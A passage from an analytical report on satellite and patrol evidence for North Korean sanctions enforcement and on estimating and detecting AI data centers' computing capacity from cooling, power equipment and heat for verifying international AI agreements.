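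Russia had an interest in the outcome, but it was right that a picture of a train does not show whether the train is carrying ammunition. Because the supplier was anonymous, readers also couldn't judge how the picture had been chosen or ask for others from the same day. In the Security Council in April 2026, Russia attacked James Byrne's links with the British military. This argument was weaker, because he had described images that others could order from three companies.

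A state can reject a conclusion without disputing the image, as China did in its answers in 2023. A government's image showed several tankers in Sansha Bay on 6 January that year. China replied that four tankers the Panel had asked about had no record of entering or leaving a Chinese port since 2020. Both could be true, because a ship can anchor in a bay without calling at a port. China also said that the coal ship Hung Bong 3 had entered and left Lianyungang empty. Images of its hold on arrival could test that claim.

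### Evidence from national patrols

Patrol aircraft and warships give governments evidence that no imaging company can withhold. New Zealand has patrolled the waters around North Korea since 2018. In April 2026 its military announced that a P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft had seen a possible illegal transfer during patrols over the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea, according to AFP. New Zealand also reported to the UN 35 "vessels of interest" suspected of carrying refined petroleum, coal, sand and iron ore.

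A patrol crew can read a ship's painted name, which a satellite cannot do. But "vessels of interest" are leads, and the report does not break them down by ship, date or cargo. The UN had no panel to investigate them in 2026, so New Zealand sent its reports to a body whose members disagree about the sanctions.

China called the patrols "disruptive and irresponsible". New Zealand rejected China's claims of harassment in the airspace. The dispute was about where and how the aircraft flew, so it did not address what they saw. But if a government restricts its patrols to avoid incidents near China, it will gather less evidence of transfers there.

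Patrols also depend on governments' choices. New Zealand, one of the eleven states in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, decides when to fly, which waters to cover and which photographs to release. Its patrols make investigators less dependent on American companies, but a state that rejects evidence from Western governments will reject these photographs too.

### What the remedies would fix

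The table shows which of the four problems each remedy would reduce. These judgments are inferences from the cases above, since nobody has tried all five remedies on North Korean shipping.

| Remedy | Loss of access | Loss of tracking coverage | Biased choice of places | Rejection by a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free European and American images | Yes, but governments can delay them | Partly, because radar shows silent ships | Yes | Yes, because anyone can download the same file |
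| Images from companies in several countries | Yes, if their governments act separately | No | No | Partly |
| Chinese commercial images | Yes, mainly outside China | No | No | Yes, in disputes with China |
| Published coordinates and dates | No | No | Only by making the choice visible | Yes |
| An international analysis unit | Only if it has its own satellites | No | Partly | Yes, if rival states share control |

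The main free images come from the European Union's Sentinel satellites and the American Landsat programme. Sentinel-2's optical images have 10-metre pixels, which are too coarse to distinguish a small tanker from a coal carrier. An analyst can still see that a ship was at Nampo on a given day, and can watch a large coal pile grow or a new pier go up over several months. Analysts can use free images to establish traffic patterns, and sometimes to disprove a ship's reported position by showing empty sea there, but not to identify a smuggling ship.

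Researchers have found the same limit in Gaza. A tool that monitored destruction there from 2023 combined European Space Agency images with detailed American ones. Abdel-Ghani reports that without the detailed images, investigators struggle to identify what kind of building was destroyed and what weapon hit it.

Governments can also restrict free satellite images. In April 2025, Sentinel images of large parts of the Red Sea were released only after 24 to 48 hours. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* suggests the aim may have been to hinder attacks on ships by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. On 26 May 2026, the United States asked the EU to delay images of the Gulf. The EU agreed in July so that others could not use the images against its interests, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026).

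The Council of the EU's decision (2026) delays Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical data by 24 hours, but only for a defined part of the Gulf of Oman. Geoawesome's *Open Earth Observation Just Became Conditional* (2026) argues that even a short delay prevents people from using the images to track events as they unfold. Day-old images are usually enough for a sanctions report, however.

The EU's decision also shows why buying images from several countries may give less protection than it seems to, since companies whose governments are close allies may stop supplying them at the same time. By early April the United States had asked every provider to withhold images of the region, and in late May it made a similar request to the EU. When American companies withheld their images, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Kevin O'Connell, a former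 director of the US Office of Space Commerce cited by Militarnyi. He was criticizing the restrictions because journalists lost the images while America's adversaries could still get them, but his account also suggests that an investigator could have found another supplier.

Buying images of the same scene from two companies works better as a check on their accuracy when the subject stays put. The companies can photograph a coal pile or a pier a day apart and show nearly the same thing, but their satellites will seldom both pass over a six-hour meeting at sea. For a ship at berth, two images from the same day would normally be enough to show that neither company had altered or misdated its picture.

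Chinese commercial images would be especially useful in disputes with China, because Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss a Chinese company's picture of a North Korean ship as a Western fabrication. But a Chinese company has reason to be careful about selling a foreign investigator images of smuggling in Chinese waters, and Beijing could tell it not to. It is more likely to provide images of the North Korean port of Nampo than of Sansha Bay in China. An American company is a poor choice for checking an American claim for similar reasons.

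Publishing coordinates and dates takes little effort and lets sceptics order images from a supplier they choose. The Federation of American Scientists' study of data centers gives a date for each site and coordinates to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 centimetres on the ground. Its pictures, including those of American sites, come from Airbus, a European company. The UN Panel of Experts gave coordinates for a North Korean rocket-engine test to the nearest second, or about 30 metres. Sceptics can use coordinates only if a satellite photographed the place at about the right time, which is likely for a port and unlikely for the open sea.

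An international body with its own analysts would not have to rely on a government's or a company's reading of an image. The Panel did some of this work itself. In 2023, for example, it studied satellite images and confirmed a think tank's report of new digging at the Yongbyon nuclear site. The European Union has a permanent unit, the EU Satellite Centre (SatCen) near Madrid, which describes its work in its latest *Annual Report* (2026). Its analysts work for the EU's member states, so Russia would be no more likely to accept their findings than those of the governments behind the monitoring team.

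Analysts still need images, but an international body could in principle buy its own satellites. Planet is building satellites for Japan, Germany and Sweden and will hand over control of them after launch, according to Asianet Newsable. A body that bought satellites on the same terms would not depend on a company's willingness to sell it images, but it would still need money and a mandate from its members. The Panel lost its mandate in 2024 because one member state voted against renewing it.

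## What a large data center shows from outside

A data center stays in place for years, whereas a tanker may spend only a day or two at a North Korean jetty. Analysts who know a data center's location can therefore photograph it repeatedly and wait for a clear sky. Its computing capacity is harder to determine, because satellites cannot photograph the chips inside the building. An agreement on AI would probably limit that capacity, which researchers often count in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip).

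Analysts photograph the equipment that powers and cools the chips. A chip does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. The operator must supply power and remove heat continuously, and at a large site both usually require big machines outdoors. A site's IT power is the power its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting, and is usually given in megawatts (MW). A site that draws 1,000 MW uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of the largest AI data centers from images, permits and company statements.

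| What an analyst looks for | What it can reveal | Pixel size needed | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared ground, foundations, steel | When work began and how far it has got | 10 m for clearing and large buildings, finer for each stage | Warehouses, factories |
| Cooling towers | How much heat the site can remove | About 0.5 m | Towers at factories and power stations |
| Air-cooled chillers | The same | 0.3 m or finer, to count the fans | Chillers on hospitals and cold stores |
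| Substations | How much grid power could reach the site | About 0.5 m | Substations that serve the neighbours |
| Gas turbines and backup generators | How much power the site could make itself | About 0.5 m | Small power stations |
| Heat | Whether equipment is running | 3.5 m to separate machines, 100 m for a whole site | Bitcoin mines, heavy industry, concrete in the sun |

### Ground, foundations and steel

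Land clearing is the easiest stage to see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* recommends free Sentinel-2 images for it, because they are frequent and their 10-metre pixels are fine enough to show bare earth and new buildings. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses the same satellites to measure the plant cover that construction removes, though this measure would be much less useful in a desert.

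The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages that follow: foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when the operator tests the site and switches it on. A warehouse goes through most of the same stages and may be just as large. The clearest difference is at the edges of the finished building, where a warehouse has loading areas and trucks, and a data center has cooling units and generators.

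The Federation's study used images to check announcements by Khazna, a company building a data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna accurately announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

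On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Images from 28 May and 10 June show builders still laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over the dark base layer, and the steel was only nearing completion on 22 August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its opening date was also wrong. In October 2024 the company had said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it had put the end of the first phase at December 2026, and in mid-November 2025 builders were still working on the roof.

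Each of these checks tested whether a large object existed on a given day, which images show well. Images reveal much less about what an object is for. In May 2024, before any announcement, the Ajman site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, and nothing in the image indicated computers.

Construction takes long enough for analysts to see most of it. Among the sites Epoch tracked in 2025, the time from first work to 1,000 MW of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Predicting when a site will reach that level is harder. In November 2025, Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to pass 1,000 MW in February 2026 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to do so in July. Epoch later estimated that Colossus 2 reached that level between April and June, and Abilene no earlier than September.

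A company that converts an existing building doesn't need to clear land or put up a steel frame, the stages that are easiest to see, so an analyst waiting for those stages would miss the project. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its first Colossus data center in a former Electrolux building in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work, a new road on the site, to 24 April 2024 and reports 100,000 chips running there by 2 September.

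The size of a building is also a rough guide to its power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) finds that the two are closely related, with an average of about 1,625 watts per square metre after outliers are removed. For Ajman, with an announced footprint of 100,000 square metres, this rule gives about 160 MW, roughly 60 per cent more than the 100 MW Khazna announced. For Colossus 2, the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet, or 93,000 square metres. The rule gives about 150 MW for it, roughly 40 per cent less than Epoch's figure of 239 MW for the site in October 2025, half a year before work began on cooling for a second building.

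### Cooling towers and chillers

Cooling equipment is the best single clue to a data center's size, because an operator cannot run chips without enough cooling. In overhead images, analysts mostly look for two kinds of machine. A cooling tower evaporates water to remove heat, and appears as a block with a few large fans on top. The fans at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 metres across, or 11 pixels in an image with half-metre pixels. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils full of refrigerant, and looks like a shipping container with a grid of small fans. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.

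Some sites also use air-cooled condensers, which release heat to dry air through arrays of large fans. These are easy to mistake for cooling towers. Epoch did so with Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, and its cooling-tower formula gave 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

Epoch distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Other buildings often have one of these, but at a large site all three together are strong evidence of a data center. They don't show that the computers are used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

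Cooling equipment is not always visible. Chillers that use water usually stand indoors. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch one of them can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. An analyst who finds no fans therefore cannot conclude that a building is empty, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

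An ordinary optical image can also show whether the fans are turning. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade leaves coloured smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats smears on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* found smears on only a few fans and construction equipment still on site, and estimated that no computing capacity was in use. Both judgments are reasonable, but fans may also turn during a test, and a busy site may need few of its fans on a cold day.

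### From fans to chips

Epoch converts what it counts in an image into computing capacity in several steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units, and record the number and diameter of the fans and the space each unit takes up.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. Multiply by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity.
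4. Divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment must also remove heat from power supplies and lights. The result is the IT power.
5. Work out which chips are probably inside, from what the owner is thought to have bought by then, and allow three months between sale and use.
6. Divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. The result is the number of chips.
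7. Multiply by the speed of each chip and divide by the speed of an H100.

In short:

IT power = cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

H100-equivalents = IT power ÷ power per chip × speed per chip ÷ speed of an H100

Epoch also estimates the site's total power, including cooling, by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's Omaha site shows how the first three steps work. Epoch counted seven towers with two fans each and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions, so the estimate was within about 1%.

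The steps from power to chips are easiest to follow at the OpenAI site in Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each of the eight buildings 103 MW of IT power. With 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a building, that is about 2,060 watts per chip. A B200 performs roughly 5 quadrillion simple calculations a second, against 1.98 quadrillion for an H100, so it counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Each building therefore has about 127,000 H100-equivalents, and all eight together have just over a million, with 824 MW of IT power.

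On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That matches the earlier figure of 103 MW per building, but the match does not test the satellite method, because the earlier figure came from Crusoe, the company that built the site. The method can be tested by how well the other evidence agrees with it. Epoch's six estimates of each building's total power, some from company statements and others from its own models of cooling and chips, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch settled on 147 MW.

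### A count of 121 chillers

Colossus 2 allows a fuller test because the number of cooling units and the owner's figures are both public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the site had 121 air-cooled chillers on 8 September 2025, enough for about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis had counted 119 two weeks earlier and also estimated roughly 200 MW.

The cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.4, the factor Epoch uses for total power at most companies' sites, so the IT power would be between about 143 and 200 MW. At Abilene's 2,060 watts per chip, that is enough for 69,000 to 97,000 chips, or roughly 175,000 to 245,000 H100-equivalents.

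An investor filing later gave the actual figures for the first group of chips: about 110,000 processors and about 210 MW. Epoch assumes the 210 MW covers only the servers and adds 14 per cent for other equipment, giving 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100-equivalents. The chiller-based estimate was therefore 12 to 37 per cent too low, though xAI may have added chillers in the six weeks between the count and the date when Epoch thinks the chips were running. Even so, someone who had a good image and guessed the chip correctly could have worked out, without the company's help, that the site held something like 100,000 modern chips.

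Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure has an 80 per cent chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. Where Epoch could check its cooling model against another estimate, the model's results were 77 to 118 per cent of that estimate. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit these cases after finding larger errors, so that range probably overstates the model's accuracy. An estimate based on chiller specifications alone could be wrong by a factor of two, because the same chiller removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

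The range for the first Colossus site was wider. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's cooling calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. A range that wide is enough to distinguish a huge site from a medium-sized one, but not to show whether an operator has exceeded a limit by ten per cent. When the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May 2026, it put the capacity at more than 300 MW and the number of chips at over 220,000, close to Epoch's later estimates of 340 MW and 230,000. The Federation's study is by someone who had worked on Epoch's project, so it is more a careful description of the method than an independent check on it.

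These external features indicate how much computing a site could run. The number of chillers is the same whether the chips are busy or idle, and operators may install spare units.

### Substations, turbines and generators

A large data center normally has a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey lot with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and thick cables, all visible at half-metre resolution. In China operators often put substations inside plain rectangular buildings, and some in the Emirates are indoors too, so an analyst who learned from American examples may overlook them. The transmission lines that bring in power are easier to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that the lines to aluminium smelters and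 desalination plants are visible even in public images, and that large data centers need comparable power. Because those plants have similar lines, a large power line alone doesn't identify a data center.

At the first Colossus site, the Federation estimated a substation's capacity by comparing it with a neighbour. Memphis's electricity company had published the capacity of one of xAI's substations as 150 MW. A third one was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The inference was sound, since the utility had said in May 2025 that it was building a 150 MW substation. But it depended on having a substation of known capacity a few hundred metres away, probably built to the same standards. Elsewhere, without such a comparison, the error could be much larger, and the substation may also serve other customers.

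Operators who can't get enough power from the grid install gas turbines, which analysts can count by their round exhaust stacks and large air filters. In 2024, according to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at the first Colossus site. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

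Someone had hired an aircraft to take those photographs because people in Memphis already suspected a breach. Satellite images could have shown the same turbines, but an analyst would have had to know how many were allowed. Because the rule limited the number of turbines, checking it only required counting them, and the evidence left little to dispute, unlike the estimates of North Korean oil. For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval, so an analyst who looked only at the data center would have missed its power plant.

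By June 2026 Epoch had three figures for the IT power of Colossus 2. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW, while the company's filing implied about 946 MW. The highest figure is about 11 per cent above the lowest. The cooling and power figures are close, which is reassuring because an operator has to expand both.

Backup generators are long, narrow boxes, usually diesel-powered, in rows beside the halls. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less. In the United States, air-quality permits list the number of generators and the power of each. A state hiding a data center would be unlikely to publish such permits, so an analyst would have to estimate power from the size of each box.

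Power is a much weaker clue at small sites. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW around the clock, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements. The demand of a smaller data center looks like that of a large hospital, hotel or refrigerated warehouse. Electricity records would help, but analysts need the utility's cooperation to get them.

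### Heat

Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so they can show whether equipment is warm. They could therefore help show when a finished building starts to run, which is what optical images show least well. At Abilene, two new buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026, but on 22 April Oracle reported only 200 MW in operation, the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch guessed that the new buildings started in late May.

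SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, fine enough to separate a row of chillers from a substation. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu promises investors proof of when a site goes live, sometimes weeks before the owner announces it. The same month, the company released an image of a very large campus at Rockdale, Texas. It said the image showed warm chillers and transformers in the running parts of the campus and none in the dormant parts (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The reports don't mention any check against the operator's records.

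The campus at Rockdale is a bitcoin mine. Its machines can't train AI, but they draw as much power and give off as much heat as AI chips would. SatVu's best-known satellite image of a computing site therefore shows one that could be mistaken for an AI data center.

Heat from sunlight can also be confused with heat from machines. At Ajman, 100 MW spread over 100,000 square metres would be 1,000 watts per square metre, about what the midday sun delivers. The machines release most of their heat in a few places, which would stand out, but sunlit roofs and car parks get hot too. Early SatVu images showed heat spreading from sunlit concrete car parks in Las Vegas, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Images taken before dawn avoid most of this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for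 a building whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day because its chips never stop, though other industries that run around the clock might show the same pattern.

A long record may mislead in the same way. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show a heat island at a data center in Pando, Uruguay. Some of that warming would have occurred with any building, since concrete and roofing get hotter than grass. To isolate the effect of the computers, researchers would need to compare the data center with a warehouse of the same age and size.

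Evaporative cooling is the biggest obstacle to estimating a data center's power use from its heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 42 kilograms of water a second, or 3,600 tonnes a day. The heat leaves as moist air only a little warmer than its surroundings, and the cooling tower stays fairly cool. A site with dry chillers releases the same heat through hot coils and warm air, so two data centers that use the same power can look very different in a thermal image.

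Between September 2025 and February 2026, xAI removed all the air-cooled chillers from its first Colossus site and relied on cooling towers instead. Epoch estimated the site's computing capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents both before and after the work. Anyone measuring the site's heat over that winter would probably have recorded a decline and might have concluded that xAI was shutting it down. An optical image would have corrected the error by showing the towers, which have the largest fans on the site.

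### The reactors at Yongbyon

Analysts of North Korea have tested thermal images much more thoroughly, at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used SatVu images to examine two reactors there. The older one, which gives off about 25 MW of heat, showed signs of operation in its hot reactor building and turbine hall, its steam, and the warm water flowing into the river. Other evidence had already shown that this reactor was running.

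The newer reactor, designed to produce 100 MW of heat, was harder to interpret. A large plume of warm water was coming from its outlet and its switchyard was hot, but its dome was much cooler than the analysts expected. They suggested that the reactor might have started at low power, or that engineers might have been testing the cooling system with heaters powered by the grid. The switchyard would be hot in either case, because current warms the equipment whether it flows in or out. The analysts left the question open and recommended watching whether the dome warmed up over the following months.

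The supplier's account is less cautious. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) reports that heat signals showing the site was operational were "clearly visible" on 23 November 2023, but that haze made them hard to distinguish on 17 November. This is hard to reconcile with the company's later claim that it can watch data centers regardless of weather. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an announcement for a seminar on a trial with the same satellite, reports confirmation that a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". The announcement includes no images or measurements, and the trial is not separate evidence if it used the same images as SatVu's account.

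*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, published by Beyond Parallel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, tested thermal imaging by comparing 29 free Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with what was known about the reactors' operation. The images never showed strong heat while the reactors were idle, but they sometimes showed little or none while a reactor was running. The results were more ambiguous at the reprocessing and enrichment plants. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 metres across, so some of the missed signals might have been visible with 3.5-metre pixels. More recently, Daily NK reported that the older reactor's building no longer looked warm from orbit, although the cooling water showed that the reactor was running.

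This suggests that heat from a data center is good evidence that something is running inside, but that a cool roof proves very little. Data centers release their heat into the air beside the building rather than into a river, which may make it easier to see. None of these studies compared thermal images of data centers with the operators' power records, so the error rate is unknown. SatVu launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and the obvious use for it would be to make this comparison at a few data centers whose owners cooperate.

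### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumed from an image. In its study, the Federation acknowledges that optical images cannot show chips or other indoor hardware, but says they are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for broad estimates of capacity.

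The objection still holds for the type of chip, as Epoch's own estimates show.

| Site | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 278 MW | 200,000 | 720 |
| Google Omaha | 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Abilene | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha | 2028 (projected) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

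The figures for Google come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. A megawatt supports about 70 per cent more computing at Abilene than it did at Colossus 1 because the chips are newer, and Epoch expects Google to get much more still from each megawatt. An analyst who estimated 100 MW from the chillers but did not know which of the first three mixtures of chips was inside would have to allow for a range of about 51,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents, including the error in the power estimate.

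Epoch narrows this range by asking who owns the site and which chips that company has bought. This works for Google or Oracle, whose purchases and construction plans leave a long public record. A government hiding a data center would try to hide the owner and the purchases too. The Federation suggests that images of the open floor during construction might show how many rows of racks the builders had planned, but it gives no example of anyone estimating capacity this way.

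The doubts raised in 2024 about estimating power now look too strong where capacity is concerned. Epoch can usually estimate a large site's capacity to within a factor of 1.4 if the cooling equipment is outdoors and the analyst identifies it correctly. Actual consumption still can't be determined, because a single image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning or how hard the chips are working. Heat measurements may eventually improve estimates of consumption.

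The study's reply is therefore right about buildings and broad capacity, and Heim and Pilz are right about chips. If an agreement limited the power of data centers, images could show that a site was several times over the limit. If it limited H100-equivalents, the same images would only be grounds for suspicion, because 100 MW of cooling could also serve a bitcoin mine or a cloud data center with no AI chips.

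## Finding a data center that nobody has reported

The estimates for Abilene, Colossus 2 and Ajman all started from a known location. A company had announced each project, and analysts then worked out how far construction had progressed and how much power the site could use. To measure an undeclared data center, the other parties to an agreement would first have to find it among all the other buildings in a country.

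### Watching a site and searching a country

Epoch AI's public catalogue of the largest AI data centers relies mostly on leads that others have published. To locate a site, its researchers look through published satellite images. If that fails, they use AI tools to search for text, such as a permit that gives an address. They count buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart.

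Searches that rely on existing reports can miss sites even when the owners aren't trying to hide them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites will be "so obscure that we won't find news, rumors, or existing databases" mentioning them. Epoch adds that the many data centers under 100 MW could together have significant computing capacity.

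Nuclear verification is a better precedent for monitoring declared sites than for finding undeclared ones. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images. The agency uses them to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections, and both tasks begin with a state's own account.

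Searching a whole country with detailed images would be expensive but not unreasonable. The lowest price that the Federation of American Scientists gives is $15 per square kilometre. At that price, one set of images of China, which covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost about $144 million. The search could be spread over a year because buildings don't move. Sentinel-2 images are free, but a data center of 2,000 square metres fills only about 20 of their pixels, too few to show what kind of cooling it has.

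### A classifier tested on known sites

Software could make the first pass through the images. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that judges from a satellite image whether a building is a data center. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, report its results in *How to Catch a GPU*. The program found every data center in its test sample with more than 10 MW of power capacity but missed all four smaller ones, which had 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

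Koopmanschap and Barten's paper gives neither the number of sites above 10 MW nor the classifier's false-alarm rate, and the perfect score is hard to interpret without them. If the sample included 20 large sites, a program that misses one in ten on average would still find all of them about 12 per cent of the time. If it included 100, the program would almost never find them all.

The four misses are also weak evidence of where detection starts to fail. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest site it missed had 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between that size and 10 MW, so the limit could lie anywhere in between. It could also be higher than 10 MW for a state that tries to hide its data centers, because nobody had tested the program on sites built to avoid detection.

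### Ten hidden sites among a million buildings

The false-alarm rate matters more in a search than in a test, because hidden data centers are a tiny fraction of a country's buildings. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centers. A classifier finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000 buildings.

If a program searched a million buildings, ten of them undeclared data centers, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would flag about 10,000 innocent buildings along with the ten data centers. Only about one flagged building in a thousand would be a violation. To keep false alarms from outnumbering hidden sites, the program could wrongly flag no more than one innocent building in 100,000. To show with reasonable confidence that it is that accurate, its developers would have to run it on about 300,000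 innocent buildings without a single false alarm.

Ten thousand flagged buildings are far fewer to check than a million. An analyst who spent five minutes on a sharper image of each would finish in about five months of full-time work, and could quickly rule out most warehouses and supermarkets. The harder cases are the buildings that still look like data centers after a person has examined them, such as bitcoin mines, cold stores and ordinary commercial data centers.

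A second kind of evidence would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If a check of electricity use also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent buildings, only about 100 of the 10,000 would remain alongside the ten real sites. But the errors would often coincide, since a bitcoin mine would look like a data center in both tests. If both tests wrongly flagged a fifth of the 10,000, 2,000 would remain.

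Every search would also miss some sites. If two independent tests each flag 90 per cent of hidden data centers, and investigators pursue only buildings flagged by both, they would investigate about eight in ten hidden sites. A stricter standard would lead to fewer accusations against innocent owners but miss more hidden sites.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how detection changes as a site gets smaller. They assume that 1,000 H100-equivalents need about 1 MW and, unless they say otherwise, that nobody is trying to hide the site.

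| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | What else looks similar | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling plant on a very large scale | Bitcoin mines, heavy industry | Hard to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some factories and large campuses | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
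| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinctive outward sign |

The argument about the 10,000 size depends on the data center having unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. Large cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of large towers beside it would look out of place.

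The figure of 2,000 square metres assumes densely packed computers. At the American average of about 1,625 watts per square metre, a 10 MW site would need about 6,200 square metres. That is still far below the size at which towers become common, so the argument still holds. But 3 per cent of a million buildings is 30,000, so a program would have to distinguish the large ground-mounted towers of a data center from smaller rooftop ones.

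At 1,000 H100-equivalents even this mismatch disappears. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW use air-cooled chillers, which also serve hospitals and mid-sized offices. Central chillers are found in 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, which contain 19 per cent of commercial floor space. At 100 H100-equivalents the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those on 43 per cent of commercial buildings. A sharper camera would not distinguish these facilities from ordinary buildings, because the equipment is the same.

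Electricity use also distinguishes large data centers better than small ones. Computers in constant use draw nearly the same power at night as by day, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, though their count probably misses company-owned and Chinese sites. Other large users also have flat demand, including cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 0.1 MW, investigators would have to distinguish a data center from millions of shops, telephone exchanges and other businesses with refrigeration or equipment that runs constantly.

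Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one open study, Clymer's. They write that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. Someone who tried harder might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that no published research reflects. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that chillers and air conditioners are ordinary equipment does not depend on Clymer's sample, so the claim that detectability declines below 10 MW is better supported than the exact point where the decline begins.

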